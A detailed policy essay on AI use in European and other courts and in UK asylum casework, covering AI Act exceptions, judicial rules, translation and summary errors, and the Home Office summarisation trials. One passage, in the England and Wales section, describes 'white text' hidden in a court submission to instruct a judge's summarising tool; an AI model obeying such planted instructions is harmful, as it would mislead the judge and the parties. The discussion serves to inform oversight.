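A system can also qualify by improving work that a person has already completed, for example by proofreading a judgment. The Commission would also allow a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft leaves open, as long as it does not suggest answers. Such a tool could help Yonas by flagging that the order detaining him never mentions his cousin's home.

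The exception for detecting patterns in past decisions would cover software that a court uses to check its own consistency. The software could, for example, compare finished bail rulings with earlier ones and flag those that look inconsistent with them. A person would have to review each flagged ruling properly, and the software could not propose a new outcome. The software would lose the exception if it also evaluated the judges' personal characteristics, as the Commission's example of a tool that assesses recruiters shows.

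Finally, a system may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as collecting and sorting prior convictions and probation reports for an officer. In asylum cases, the Commission allows transcription, translation and "neutral summaries" of interviews under this exception. A summary does not qualify if it assesses credibility, connects the applicant's words to the legal criteria or adds something the applicant never said.

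A summary can do harm without any of these faults. If an applicant mentions a beating once in a long interview, a tool could leave it out without giving advice or a score or inventing facts. The draft forbids additions to a summary but has no matching rule on omissions, which every summary must make. The Commission is also stricter about courts, where a tool that summarises the key arguments of a hearing may be high-risk. Similar software could therefore come with legal safeguards when a judge uses it but none when an asylum officer does.

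Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. The Commission describes a tool for repetitive court cases that groups claims by their facts, finds similar past rulings and suggests text for the new ruling. The part that groups claims could be exempt if a court used it alone. When the three parts form one product, all of them are high-risk because together they may influence the judgment.

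None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers a reoffending score but not necessarily merely sorting people by age or sex. An AI system that produces such a score is therefore always high-risk, even if the score is only a small part of the case file. This is the clearest rule in the scheme, because the provider cannot argue that the score had little influence.

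### Providers that classify themselves out

The provider assesses whether its own system qualifies for an exception, and it saves money if the system does. Words like "preparatory" and "neutral" give it a lot of discretion. Once a system meets one of the conditions, nobody has to assess its risk separately, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. When a ministry builds its own tool for cases it decides, it also determines whether the tool needs safeguards.

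Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system is high-risk. An asylum seeker has no such right if an exempt tool summarised their interview.

The Commission points to several safeguards. Before putting an exempt system on the market or into use, the provider must write down which exception applies and why, explain why the system does not profile anyone, and register it in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can request this assessment at any time and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

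These safeguards make a false classification easier to prove, but an authority first has to suspect one. The authority can request the written assessment, but the person whose file the tool processed doesn't receive it. The database won't help that person much either, because the Act places entries for policing and migration systems in a section closed to the public. The tool's buyer is better placed to notice a problem, but the Commission only encourages buyers to check the database.

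### The ban on predicting crime from a profile alone

Article 5(1)(d) bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

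The EU AI Act bans police software that ranks a town's residents by how likely they are to commit burglary if it uses only their age, debts and family background. A map of where burglaries are likely to happen is legal and not classed as high-risk, because it makes no prediction about an identifiable person.

Most of the scores that courts and prisons use fall between these two cases. The Commission classes them as high-risk but not banned, because a conviction or detention on suspicion provides verifiable facts that link the person to a crime. This argument is reasonable for a convicted prisoner but weaker for a suspect like Yonas, whose detention mainly shows that the police suspect him. Even a well-established fact about a past offence does not verify a forecast of the next one, and the forecast may rest largely on other information. The Commission's example of a lawful prison tool can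 use "socio-economic data".

The ban, like Article 22 of the GDPR, depends heavily on the word "solely", so one verifiable fact about a crime can be enough to exempt a tool, whatever else goes into the score. In practice, the ban mainly protects people whom nobody has yet connected to an offence, and it leaves bail and parole scores to the high-risk rules.

### What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

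These duties would improve Yonas's hearing in at least one way. His judge needs to interpret the score correctly, and she would struggle to do so if her screen showed only "high risk" and not that 70 of every 100 similar defendants came back to court. The provider would have to fix this in the design, before any judge relied on the label.

Article 14 deals much more with what overseers are able to do than with what they actually do. It does not set a minimum time for reviewing each file or require a court to count how often its judges depart from the tool's score. A court could meet every requirement and still follow the tool in all its cases.

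The rule for biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database, comes closer to controlling the decision. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match is most likely to lead to detention.

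### The delay to December 2027

None of the high-risk duties in these areas applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which providers can follow to show they comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

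The requirements of Article 14 do not apply until December 2027, so a court can introduce a tool for drafting judgments before then without meeting them. The ban on predicting crime from a profile already applies, as do data protection law and the rules that courts have adopted for themselves.

Systems already in use may have longer to comply. In the May draft, which still used the original starting date, the Commission explained that older systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. On that timetable, a prison that bought a reoffending score in 2025 could use it for five years before the Act's oversight requirements applied.

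## Rules that reserve judgment to human judges

The AI Act's duties for courts do not start until December 2027, so for now national law and the judiciary's own rules govern how European judges use AI. Most courts elsewhere also depend on rules of this kind. Almost all of these rules reserve the decision to a human judge, but they differ on how much of the work leading up to it a human must also do. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has a chatbot check his finished judgments, which judges in New South Wales are not allowed to do.

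### What each wording forbids

The narrowest rules reserve only the final decision for judges. Brazil's 2025 resolution lets judges use AI as support under human supervision and leaves them responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, an Australian government advisory body. In its opinions of December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court similarly barred AI from deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology develops, and allowed its results to serve only as a reference. Under such rules, Yonas's judge could read the AI summary, consider the score and sign the AI's draft order, as long as she had herself decided to detain him.

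The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate their authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". The same rule therefore applies to AI and human staff, and the council accepts that asking an assistant to proofread or using speech recognition is not delegation. The Federal Court of Canada, which reviews immigration and asylum decisions, has gone further by promising not to use AI, and automated decision-making tools in particular, in its judgments and orders, including the reasons for them, without first consulting the public.

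Other rules expressly reserve the reasoning to judges. The High Court of Kerala, in India, bars the use of AI as a substitute for legal reasoning or to produce "any findings, reliefs, order or judgement under any circumstances". In a case like Yonas's, whether he has a stable address is a finding, so a judge who took it from an AI draft would break the rule even if she weighed the rest of the case herself.

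Colombia's leading ruling, T-323 of 2024, concerned a judge who had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from certain medical fees and put the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court held that he had not violated due process, because he had reached his decision and his reasons for it before he consulted the chatbot. But the court insisted that AI must not replace human reasoning. Under that approach, the answers could have been a more serious problem if the judge had read them before deciding.

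New South Wales has the strictest wording in the comparison. Guidelines that its Chief Justice issued in November 2024 forbid judges to use generative AI to formulate their reasons, or to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for them. Judges also may not use it to edit or proofread a judgment, or enter any part of a draft into a generative AI program. They may use it for secondary legal research if they verify the results. The guidelines cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to a bail score from a points table, even though such a score affects whether someone goes to jail more directly than proofreading does.

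| Rule | What it reserves to the judge | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2025 | The final decision | Resolution of the national judicial council |
| China, 2022 | The decision | Supreme People's Court policy |
| Canada, Federal Court | Judgments, orders and reasons, until a public consultation | Court policy |
| Colombia, T-323 of 2024 | The decision and the reasoning | Constitutional Court ruling |
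| Kerala | Findings, relief, orders and legal reasoning | High Court policy |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Interpreting law, assessing facts and evidence, adopting orders | Statute |
| England and Wales, 2026 | Outcome, reasoning, assessment of evidence, discretion | Judicial policy |
| New South Wales, 2024 | Reasons, analysis of evidence, editing | Chief Justice's guidelines |
| Victoria | The decision and the reasons for it | Proposal |

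### Italy's statute and its Copilot trial

Italy is one of the few countries to put this rule in a statute. Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The Vatican has a rule in almost the same words. Rivacrugnola (2026) calls the Italian provision a "riserva di umanità" (reservation of humanity).

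The same law has different rules for other public officials. Under Article 14, AI may support the work that leads to an administrative decision, but the person deciding keeps that power and is solely responsible for the decision. The article does not reserve the assessment of evidence to a person. An Italian immigration officer therefore seems to have more freedom than a judge to rely on a tool's result when deciding whether a document is genuine.

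Article 15 does not specify when help with evidence becomes a decision about it. The Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), the governing body of Italy's judges and prosecutors, tried to answer that question in its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025). It adopted them in October 2025 and updated them on 22 July 2026, after courts had tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (Iannone, 2026) sets out the new rules. Judges may now use Copilot on case documents, as an experiment, to reconstruct what the file contains but not to evaluate it. They can use it to classify documents, analyse and compare the parties' positions, and summarise filings for classification and archiving. They may not let it formulate the operative part of a ruling,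 which states what the court orders, or entrust it with drafting judicial decisions.

The CSM also allows AI to help fill in standard forms, including European arrest warrants, which ask another EU country to arrest and surrender someone. The judge must supervise the process and complete the form. Iannone, who sits on the Naples Court of Appeal, distinguishes between entering a name and filling in a field that calls for a legal classification or a view on proportionality. That distinction seems right, because the second kind of entry may be part of the case for arresting the person.

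Iannone also doubts that reconstruction is neutral. The order in which a tool presents documents and the categories it puts them in can affect which facts stand out to a judge and how the judge first frames the case. She wants these tools to work with fixed categories, give the source of every statement, and flag omissions and uncertainty, but she doesn't conclude that judges should give them up. If the summary in Yonas's case had linked "no settled address" to its source, his judge would have seen that he had mentioned staying with his cousin, but would still not have known about the two weeks missing from the translation.

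The CSM reported errors in the trial that give judges reason to check Copilot's output carefully. In one cataloguing task, Copilot referred to a municipality that does not exist, although it had been told to use only the documents supplied. It also inserted fictitious links and tended to give a firm answer where it should have pointed out that information was missing. The CSM concluded that standard Copilot is not an adequate long-term solution for the courts. It still allowed judges to use the tool on case files, provided they are trained, use structured prompts, stay within the justice ministry's own system and validate any output before it goes further. Iannone argues that this validation should require the judge to do something verifiable, such as comparing a passage with its source, because clicking a button marked "continue" would prove very little.

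Article 15 also puts the justice ministry in charge of authorising the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act. The ministry must first consult the national AI authorities. In England and Wales, a steering group led by a judge assesses new tools. The Italian arrangement fits less well with Satterthwaite's view that judges should choose which tools their courts adopt, though the CSM still decides what to recommend to judges about using them.

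### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance on AI applies to judges, tribunal members, clerks and assistants, so it covers the tribunals that hear asylum appeals as well as the criminal courts. It lists summarising text, preparing presentations and administrative work as potentially useful tasks for AI, but does not recommend using AI for legal research or legal analysis.

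This division is better explained by how easily the judge can check the result than by how close the task is to the outcome. A summary of the evidence can influence a bail decision more than a search for case law can, but the judge has the documents in front of her and can compare them with the summary. She cannot tell which rulings a chatbot failed to find unless she repeats the search. The guidance does accept using AI to remind her of law she would recognise as correct. It also says that chatbots appear to have learned from material on the internet, so their account of the law often relies heavily on American and historic sources.

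The stated objection to using AI for legal analysis is that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This describes the products available in 2025, so the objection will carry less weight as they improve. It also doesn't directly address the two secure systems that the judiciary now has, according to the New Law Journal: a version of Copilot open to all judges and another system that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice developed.

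Scottish Legal News reported that in June 2026 the ministry announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges, which would analyse case material, research precedents and identify cases ready for trial. The ministry promised tightly controlled tests and said AI would play no part in judicial decisions. The current guidance recommends against using AI for legal research, which is one of the uses the ministry wants to test. The trial does not necessarily contradict the guidance, because it would use a secure tool and the guidance is aimed mainly at public chatbots.

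The position statement of 9 October 2026 fills part of this gap. It is addressed to senior judges, who decide with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the ministry which tools the courts introduce, while the guidance covers what individual judges do in their own work. The statement bans AI that determines outcomes or displaces a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, however well the technology performs.

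The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Rose reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, with business-grade data protection and web access switched off. Pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and tested how much human checking the results need.

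The word "displace" makes the statement difficult to apply. A judge who reads an AI summary and then the whole file has not let the tool displace her assessment of the evidence, but the summary may have influenced what she looked for. When she checks it against the file, she can catch a false statement more easily than a misleading emphasis. The guidance also warns of "white text", which is writing hidden in a document so that a computer can read it but a person can't see it. A party could use it to hide an instruction to the judge's summarising tool in an ordinary submission. The judge might not discover the instruction even if she fulfils her duty to read the underlying documents.

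Birss told an event in London that once he has finished writing a judgment, he uploads it to the secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. The chatbot is not always correct, but it often finds places where he could be clearer. "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," he said. He compared this with the help judges get from clerks and assistants.

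By that point the judge has already reasoned through the case, so there is little danger that the tool will do it for him. Some danger remains, because if the chatbot flags a conflict between a finding on page 3 and the conclusion on page 20, the judge can resolve it by changing either one. But a rule that stops a judge from looking for such contradictions also has a drawback, because the person affected may have to appeal to get them corrected. The New South Wales ban is easier to apply, but the English practice seems more likely to produce sound judgments, provided the judge reconsiders any flagged passage for himself.

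### The Victorian study and the problem with lists

When the Victorian Law Reform Commission examined the use of AI in courts, Victoria's courts had issued no guidance on AI for judges, apart from a short passage in guidelines for litigants. The state's Supreme Court told the Commission that none was planned. The Commission recommended that the Chief Justice consider public guidelines for all judicial officers, including a ban on using AI for judicial decision-making.

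Everyone the Commission consulted supported such a ban, but they differed on what it should cover. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to bar AI even from "providing material to be used in arriving at a decision", which would rule out a case summary. The Victorian Bar wanted to exclude generative AI from analysing evidence and from writing, editing or proofreading judgments. The Supreme Court opposed restrictions on AI that only supports decision-making.

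Some of the Commission's reasons for the ban concern defects in the tools, such as invented facts, bias and a tendency to repeat past decisions, which could stop the common law from developing. Others concern the role of a judge. Chief Justice Gageler of the High Court of Australia thinks a language model trained on law reports could probably write something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. He also expects its predictive power to approach or even surpass an individual judge's, now or within two years. In response to this kind of possibility, law professor Lyria Bennett Moses argues that forecasting the result of a case or imitating the text of a ruling does not amount to exercising judgment, and that how a court reaches a decision matters as much as its content.

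Her argument resembles the majority's view in *Pintarich* that a decision needs a mental process. It is the stronger basis for a permanent ban, because better software can remove the defects but cannot turn a simulation into a judge's own reasoning. It will not persuade someone who cares mainly about getting the right result. A defendant wrongly held in jail may reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a thoughtful judge who makes a mistake. But he also has an interest in having the decision made by someone who must consider what he says and answer for the decision.

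The proposed wording forbids judicial officers from delegating decision-making to AI but allows them to use it as support. They "must continue to turn their minds to the evidence and submissions before them", formulate reasons and decide according to law. The Commission takes this to mean they must verify all AI outputs.

The Commission declined to recommend a list of permitted tasks because it concluded that any list would soon be out of date. It preferred an assurance framework, a structured way for courts to assess the risks of each tool before judges get it. Its comparison had also shown that courts disagree, especially about legal research. Utah allows AI for research and for preparing draft documents. New Zealand and Hong Kong call for extra care with research, New South Wales warns of AI's limitations, and England and Wales recommend against using it for this purpose. For legal analysis,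 New Zealand asks for extra care and Hong Kong advises against using AI. The Commission noted that much of the discussion concerns public tools rather than closed systems like those that courts or legal publishers build. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because courts have different products in mind.

According to Iannone, UNESCO's guidelines of December 2025 recommend ten uses of generative AI tools to judges, following a consultation that drew more than a hundred contributions from 41 countries. Several uses are clerical, such as correcting administrative drafts and reorganising references. Others are closer to legal reasoning, including structuring arguments and examining alternative explanations of legal questions. None involves AI writing a judgment or its reasons autonomously. A New South Wales judge who used a chatbot to structure her arguments, as UNESCO suggests, could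 well breach her own court's guidelines.

The Commission's refusal to sort tasks in the guidelines leaves judges with less help than it may appear to. Its report does sort them. Correcting grammar, making chronologies and summarising count as support, while translation, complex research and restructuring material need caution. The ban may also prevent the use of predictive analytics and of AI assistants that check and comment on drafts. A judge who read only the proposed wording would be unlikely to guess that it might rule out such assistants, since she can ask for comments on a draft and still turn her mind to the evidence. England and Wales updated their guidance twice in 2025, in April and October, which supports the Commission's point that lists go out of date but also shows that a judiciary can keep one under review.

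### Whether judges must disclose

The comparison groups disclosure rules by whether judges must disclose AI use, should consider disclosing it or need not disclose it. Colombia requires judges and court staff to state whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision, for the sake of transparency and integrity. The Vatican requires disclosure of AI-generated content. A draft of the UNESCO guidelines recommended that judges put text from a chatbot in quotation marks and cite it like any other source. The final guidelines call for transparency towards the parties and for judicial organisations to label documents produced with AI support.

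California asks judges to consider disclosure when they use generative AI to create content for the public. England and Wales and New Zealand do not generally require disclosure. The English guidance treats AI as another form of research or preparatory work, which judges have never had to describe.

Two of the Commission's examples fit its headings poorly. It lists Canada's Federal Court under required disclosure, but the court promised to consult the public before using AI in judgments. The public would learn about a policy from that consultation, but a litigant would not learn what happened in her case. The Illinois rule, listed under "not required", concerns disclosure in pleadings, which the parties file, so we learn little from it about judges.

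Victoria's Supreme Court gave the fullest argument against disclosure, telling the Commission that a court's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct any error in them. Appeals work well for mistakes of law, which an appeal court can see in the written reasons, but badly for facts that went missing before the judge began to write, as in Yonas's case. A working group of the New York City Bar Association takes the opposite view, listing easier appellate review, accountability and public understanding among the benefits of disclosure.

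The Commission took a position between them. It recommended that courts publish an inventory of the AI tools available to judges. It did not recommend disclosure by individual judges, because it saw less need for it where a tool only supports their work and does not affect the outcome. An inventory would let Yonas's lawyer find out that the court has a summarising tool and ask whether the judge used it, but the judge might not have to answer. The condition about outcomes is also hard to apply, because the judge who decides that a summary did not affect the result may be the person least able to notice that it did.

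A duty to disclose can still miss the AI tools that matter most. The UNESCO draft covered AI-drafted text and AI used openly in a hearing, but would not clearly have covered a summary that a judge read beforehand and never quoted. Colombia's wider wording would be more likely to cover that. The gap in Italy is more surprising, because public administrations there must ensure that people can learn how an AI system works and that its use is traceable, while Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's law gives litigants no matching assurance about judges.

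Some courts also require judges' staff to disclose their use of AI to the judge. In New South Wales, judges should require this of associates and researchers who use generative AI, and those staff must verify the output. A judge cannot take responsibility for an AI error if she thinks a colleague wrote the passage. Victoria's Supreme Court considered such a duty unnecessary because judges and their associates already speak frankly with each other. The Commission decided to encourage staff to tell judges when they use AI.

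### Binding force and breach

Of these texts, only Italy's is an act of a national parliament, although some American states have legislated on AI in criminal justice, as Virginia did in 2025. Colombia's comes from its Constitutional Court. Most of the others are policies or guidelines that judiciaries wrote for their own members. Iannone notes that the CSM's recommendations lack the force of law. UNESCO's guidelines are not legally binding either. The Victorian Law Reform Commission regards guidelines for judges as mainly educational.

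Even a binding rule may not specify what happens when a judge breaks it. Article 15 of the Italian law sets no penalty and does not specify whether a ruling stands if a machine assessed the evidence. A party would probably have to find out about the machine's role and raise it on appeal. Under the English guidance, a judge who accidentally discloses confidential information to a chatbot should contact her leadership judge and the Judicial Office, but there is no similar procedure for a judge who adopts a chatbot's reasoning. Under Kerala's policy, a judge who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action.

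Lawyers face clearer consequences than judges for errors made with AI. In June 2026 Italy's Court of Cassation ruled on an appeal that cited non-existent or altered precedents, which the court attributed to AI. It held that filing such an appeal without the slightest check justified a higher financial penalty, because the lawyer who signs a document remains responsible for it. Iannone thinks the same standard of care could extend to the whole justice system. That would be fair to lawyers, who currently risk a penalty for an error that a judge might only have to correct.

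Ordinary appeal law may offer more protection than the AI rules do. Australian judges have a duty to attend to the evidence and to give reasons, and courts have traditionally used those reasons to check whether the judge considered the issues. This check becomes less reliable when software can write convincing reasons for a judge who never considered the issues. In *Cesan*, the High Court of Australia ordered new trials because the trial judge had repeatedly fallen asleep during the hearing. An appeal court could apply the same principle to a judge who signed an AI draft without reading it. But the parties cannot see a judge working alone on a draft, whereas people in the courtroom could see the judge in *Cesan* sleeping.

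## Translation, transcription, summaries and legal research

Most court rules let software translate, transcribe and summarise, and some let it do legal research, because in these tasks it only assists a person, who still makes the decision. But a judge or an official can correct an error only if they can notice it, and errors are much easier to notice in some of these tasks than in others.

| Task | What goes in and comes out | Who could notice an error | How the error reaches the outcome |
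|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a judgment | A finished ruling becomes the same ruling in another language | Anyone who reads both languages | It comes too late for that decision, but can mislead people who rely on the translation |
| Translating testimony | A person's account becomes text in the official's language | Someone who knows both languages and has the original words | It looks like a contradiction or a missing fact |
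| Transcription | A recording becomes text | Someone who was there or replays the recording | Judges quote the text as evidence |
| Summaries | A long file becomes a page or two | Someone who reads the whole file | The official never asks about what is missing |
| Legal research | A question becomes a list of cases or an answer | Someone who looks up each case, or repeats the search to find missing ones | A false or one-sided account of the law supports the ruling |

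### Translating judgments and translating testimony

India's Supreme Court gives its judgments in English, which many of the people affected cannot read. Its software, SUVAS, translates them into 18 Indian languages, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. A message circulated among the Delhi District Courts (2023) reports a meeting on 12 September 2023 about the court's goal of translating some 36,000 judgments into Hindi by 26 November, or about 480 a day. The Supreme Court asked the High Courts to set up panels of human translators, including retired judicial officers. The total later reached 36,324 judgments in Hindi and 42,765 translations in the other 17 languages, according to an answer to the Parliament of India.

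Retired judicial officers, translators and advocates vet the AI translations for 100 rupees a page. The flat fee gives them little reason to spend extra time on a difficult page. The law minister, Meghwal, told parliament that a committee headed by a Supreme Court judge also monitors the work. In another answer, Meghwal (2025) said the court counts translation accuracy and the need for manual checking among its main difficulties with AI. By then, 14 High Courts were using AI to translate judgments.

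These checks suit the task because the reviewer has both texts, the English version remains the authentic one, and the judges have already decided the case. An error can still hurt someone, such as a litigant who reads in Hindi that he has 90 days to appeal when he has 30, but anyone who compares the two versions can find it. Canada's Federal Court has also tried using AI to translate its decisions between English and French, and its 2023 principles on AI call for people to verify the output.

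An asylum seeker's account is often the main evidence in the case, and officials test it by comparing what the person said on different occasions. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan who lost her asylum case in the United States because her written application did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through an event alone, but the application seemed to place other people with her. A translator, Uma Mirkhail, later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

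The mistranslated sentence was grammatical and plausible, so a reader who knew only English had no reason to suspect the translation. To that reader, the applicant appeared to have changed her story, which officials commonly treat as a sign of lying. The European Commission would leave tools that mark word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Such a tool would have made matters worse here by highlighting the discrepancy.

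Accuracy also varies greatly by language. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions and found that it kept the meaning of 94 per cent of the statements in Spanish but only 55 per cent in Armenian. An authority should measure each language separately, because the average across all the languages in the study was above 80 per cent, which hid the poor result in Armenian. The figures are a poor guide to today's error rates, because translation software has improved a great deal since then and the study tested translation from English, whereas an asylum office needs translation into English.

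A translation tool that gets 99 sentences in 100 right will still make about six mistakes in a 600-sentence interview account, and a single mistake can look like a contradiction. The Indian method of checking would work here too, but it needs a recording of the original words and a reviewer who speaks the language. An asylum office that brings in software because it can't find enough interpreters will have trouble finding such a reviewer.

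### Transcripts in court

India's Supreme Court has used AI since February 2023 to transcribe oral arguments, particularly before its Constitution Benches, which decide major constitutional questions. In those hearings, experienced lawyers argue points of law, usually after putting their arguments in writing too. Transcribing witness testimony is riskier because if the software drops "not" from "I did not see him", the sentence still reads well but means the opposite.

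The people in the courtroom could catch an error in the transcript while they still remember the answer. Months later, an appeal judge would have to replay the recording, and she would need a reason to check that answer. A transcription tool could help by linking each line to its place in the audio and marking words transcribed with low confidence.

In England and Wales, HMCTS promises to start small, test and then grow with the transcription and summary tools it is exploring, but its April 2026 overview gives no error rates. The judges' secure version of Copilot went through a data protection assessment, according to a justice minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. In a 2025 ruling, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were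 accurate. He said the case suited this method because both sides had set out their positions in writing and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. Asylum caseworkers usually have to decide whether someone is honest.

### The Home Office trials

British asylum caseworkers work from interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office has given them two AI tools, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat window that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled.

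The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools in 2024. The ACS pilot ran for two eight-week periods in two offices, with 60 caseworkers using the tool in the first period and 45 in the second. In each period, 15 others worked without it. For APS, the Home Office compared 50 users with 30 non-users in two other offices. It picked the offices because they were available, and the caseworkers logged their own cases.

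| Result | ACS (interview summaries) | APS (policy search) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who answered the survey | 26 of 60 in the first period | 39 of 50 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |
| Confidence in the output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |
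| Quality of the output | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | Enough information and references for 82% of queries |

Ministers and campaigners have both quoted the 23 per cent as a measure of caseworkers' doubts. With 26 replies, it amounts to about six people. (Another six answered after the second period, but the Home Office left them out because so few had replied.)

Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the faulty 9 per cent from the pilot. The Home Office then found that the quality of decisions was similar with and without ACS. But because caseworkers received only approved summaries, the pilot could not show what they would do with a faulty one.

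The measure of quality was also weak. The Home Office relied on Calibre, its internal system for scoring casework. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports senior caseworkers' ratings of the technical specialists who help run those quality checks. In the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, only 28 per cent of those ratings on decisions were satisfactory. Such a system could easily miss a modest effect from a new tool.

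None of the caseworkers interviewed after the pilots felt that the tool's summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because users also reported that the summary oriented them to the basis of the claim. A caseworker who starts from the tool's account of a claim has already been influenced by it, though perhaps harmlessly.

### From the pilot to every asylum claim

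The Home Office gave APS to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and brought ACS into operation on 27 April 2026. Nobody now approves each summary before it reaches a caseworker. Instead, specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22 per cent) failed a first assessment, Illingworth reports. That is more than twice the failure rate in the pilot. The specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

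The Home Office hasn't made clear what counts as a failure or how it chose the 56. If the second stage was a closer look at doubtful summaries, the final rate may be about 15 per cent (30 out of 203). Some of the increase since the pilot could also come from stricter marking. Even so, neither figure is evidence that the tool improved between the pilot and the rollout.

Open Rights Group objects that the sample covers only about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases. A sample of 203 is large enough for a rough estimate, provided the Home Office drew it at random. The unsampled summaries are a greater problem. At a failure rate of 15 per cent, caseworkers would have received about 10,000 unfit summaries in those months, with no specialist to remove them.

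Caseworkers are meant to be the safeguard. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says they must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI output against its source. Both can be true, since a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. ACS users reviewed transcripts 32 per cent faster, in roughly 49 minutes on average instead of 72. Some of that may be real efficiency, because a story is easier to follow when the reader already knows its outline, but some may come from skimming the pages that the summary seemed to cover.

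Caseworkers have strong reasons to skim. In the inspector's 2025 survey, 84 per cent thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and only 2 per cent thought they prioritised quality. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, so many who use the summaries have little experience of what a good one should contain. Of 252 caseworkers, 38 had used AI tools other than the two official ones, and Tuckett found evidence of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose, though judges hearing asylum appeals may have it on their computers.

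APS is easier to check than ACS because it gives references and caseworkers are supposed to open the full policy note. But its errors could spread further, since a bad interview summary affects one applicant, while a misleading answer about conditions in Eritrea could affect every Eritrean whose caseworker asks a similar question. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that expert testing of APS was continuing. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Stopping it is hard to justify, because the tool's source documents keep changing.

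The promised gains are not visible in the asylum system as a whole. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staffing or policy could explain both changes, so they don't prove that the tools slow decisions down. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. The borders inspector has asked it for more information while choosing next year's inspections, Bot Mutiny reports, and the Home Office has promised to publish new evaluations. Norris told Parliament in March that the Home Office is also developing an assistant that helps caseworkers write decision letters. If that assistant worked from the summaries, a fact missing from a summary could also be missing from the reasons in the letter.

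### Why an omission is harder to notice

If a transcript contains 600 statements and its summary 25, a caseworker can catch an invented statement by looking up those 25 in the transcript. To catch an omission, she has to read all 600 and decide whether each one belonged in the summary, which takes at least as long as working without the tool. Even the shorter check is laborious in ACS, because its designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple.

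A detail invented in a summary may also clash with something else in the file, such as a date or a place, so a reader may notice it. An omission rarely causes such a clash, because everything left in the summary can be true. The Home Office's quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted, and she can truthfully answer yes even if she missed a sentence on page 31.

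Applicants would notice such a gap at once if they could see the summary, because they know what they said and what they thought was important. As it is, they may discover it in the refusal letter, where it will look as if the caseworker ignored or disbelieved them, and they will have to appeal to put it right. Letting applicants correct the summary would take time and require translation, but they are the people best able to check it.

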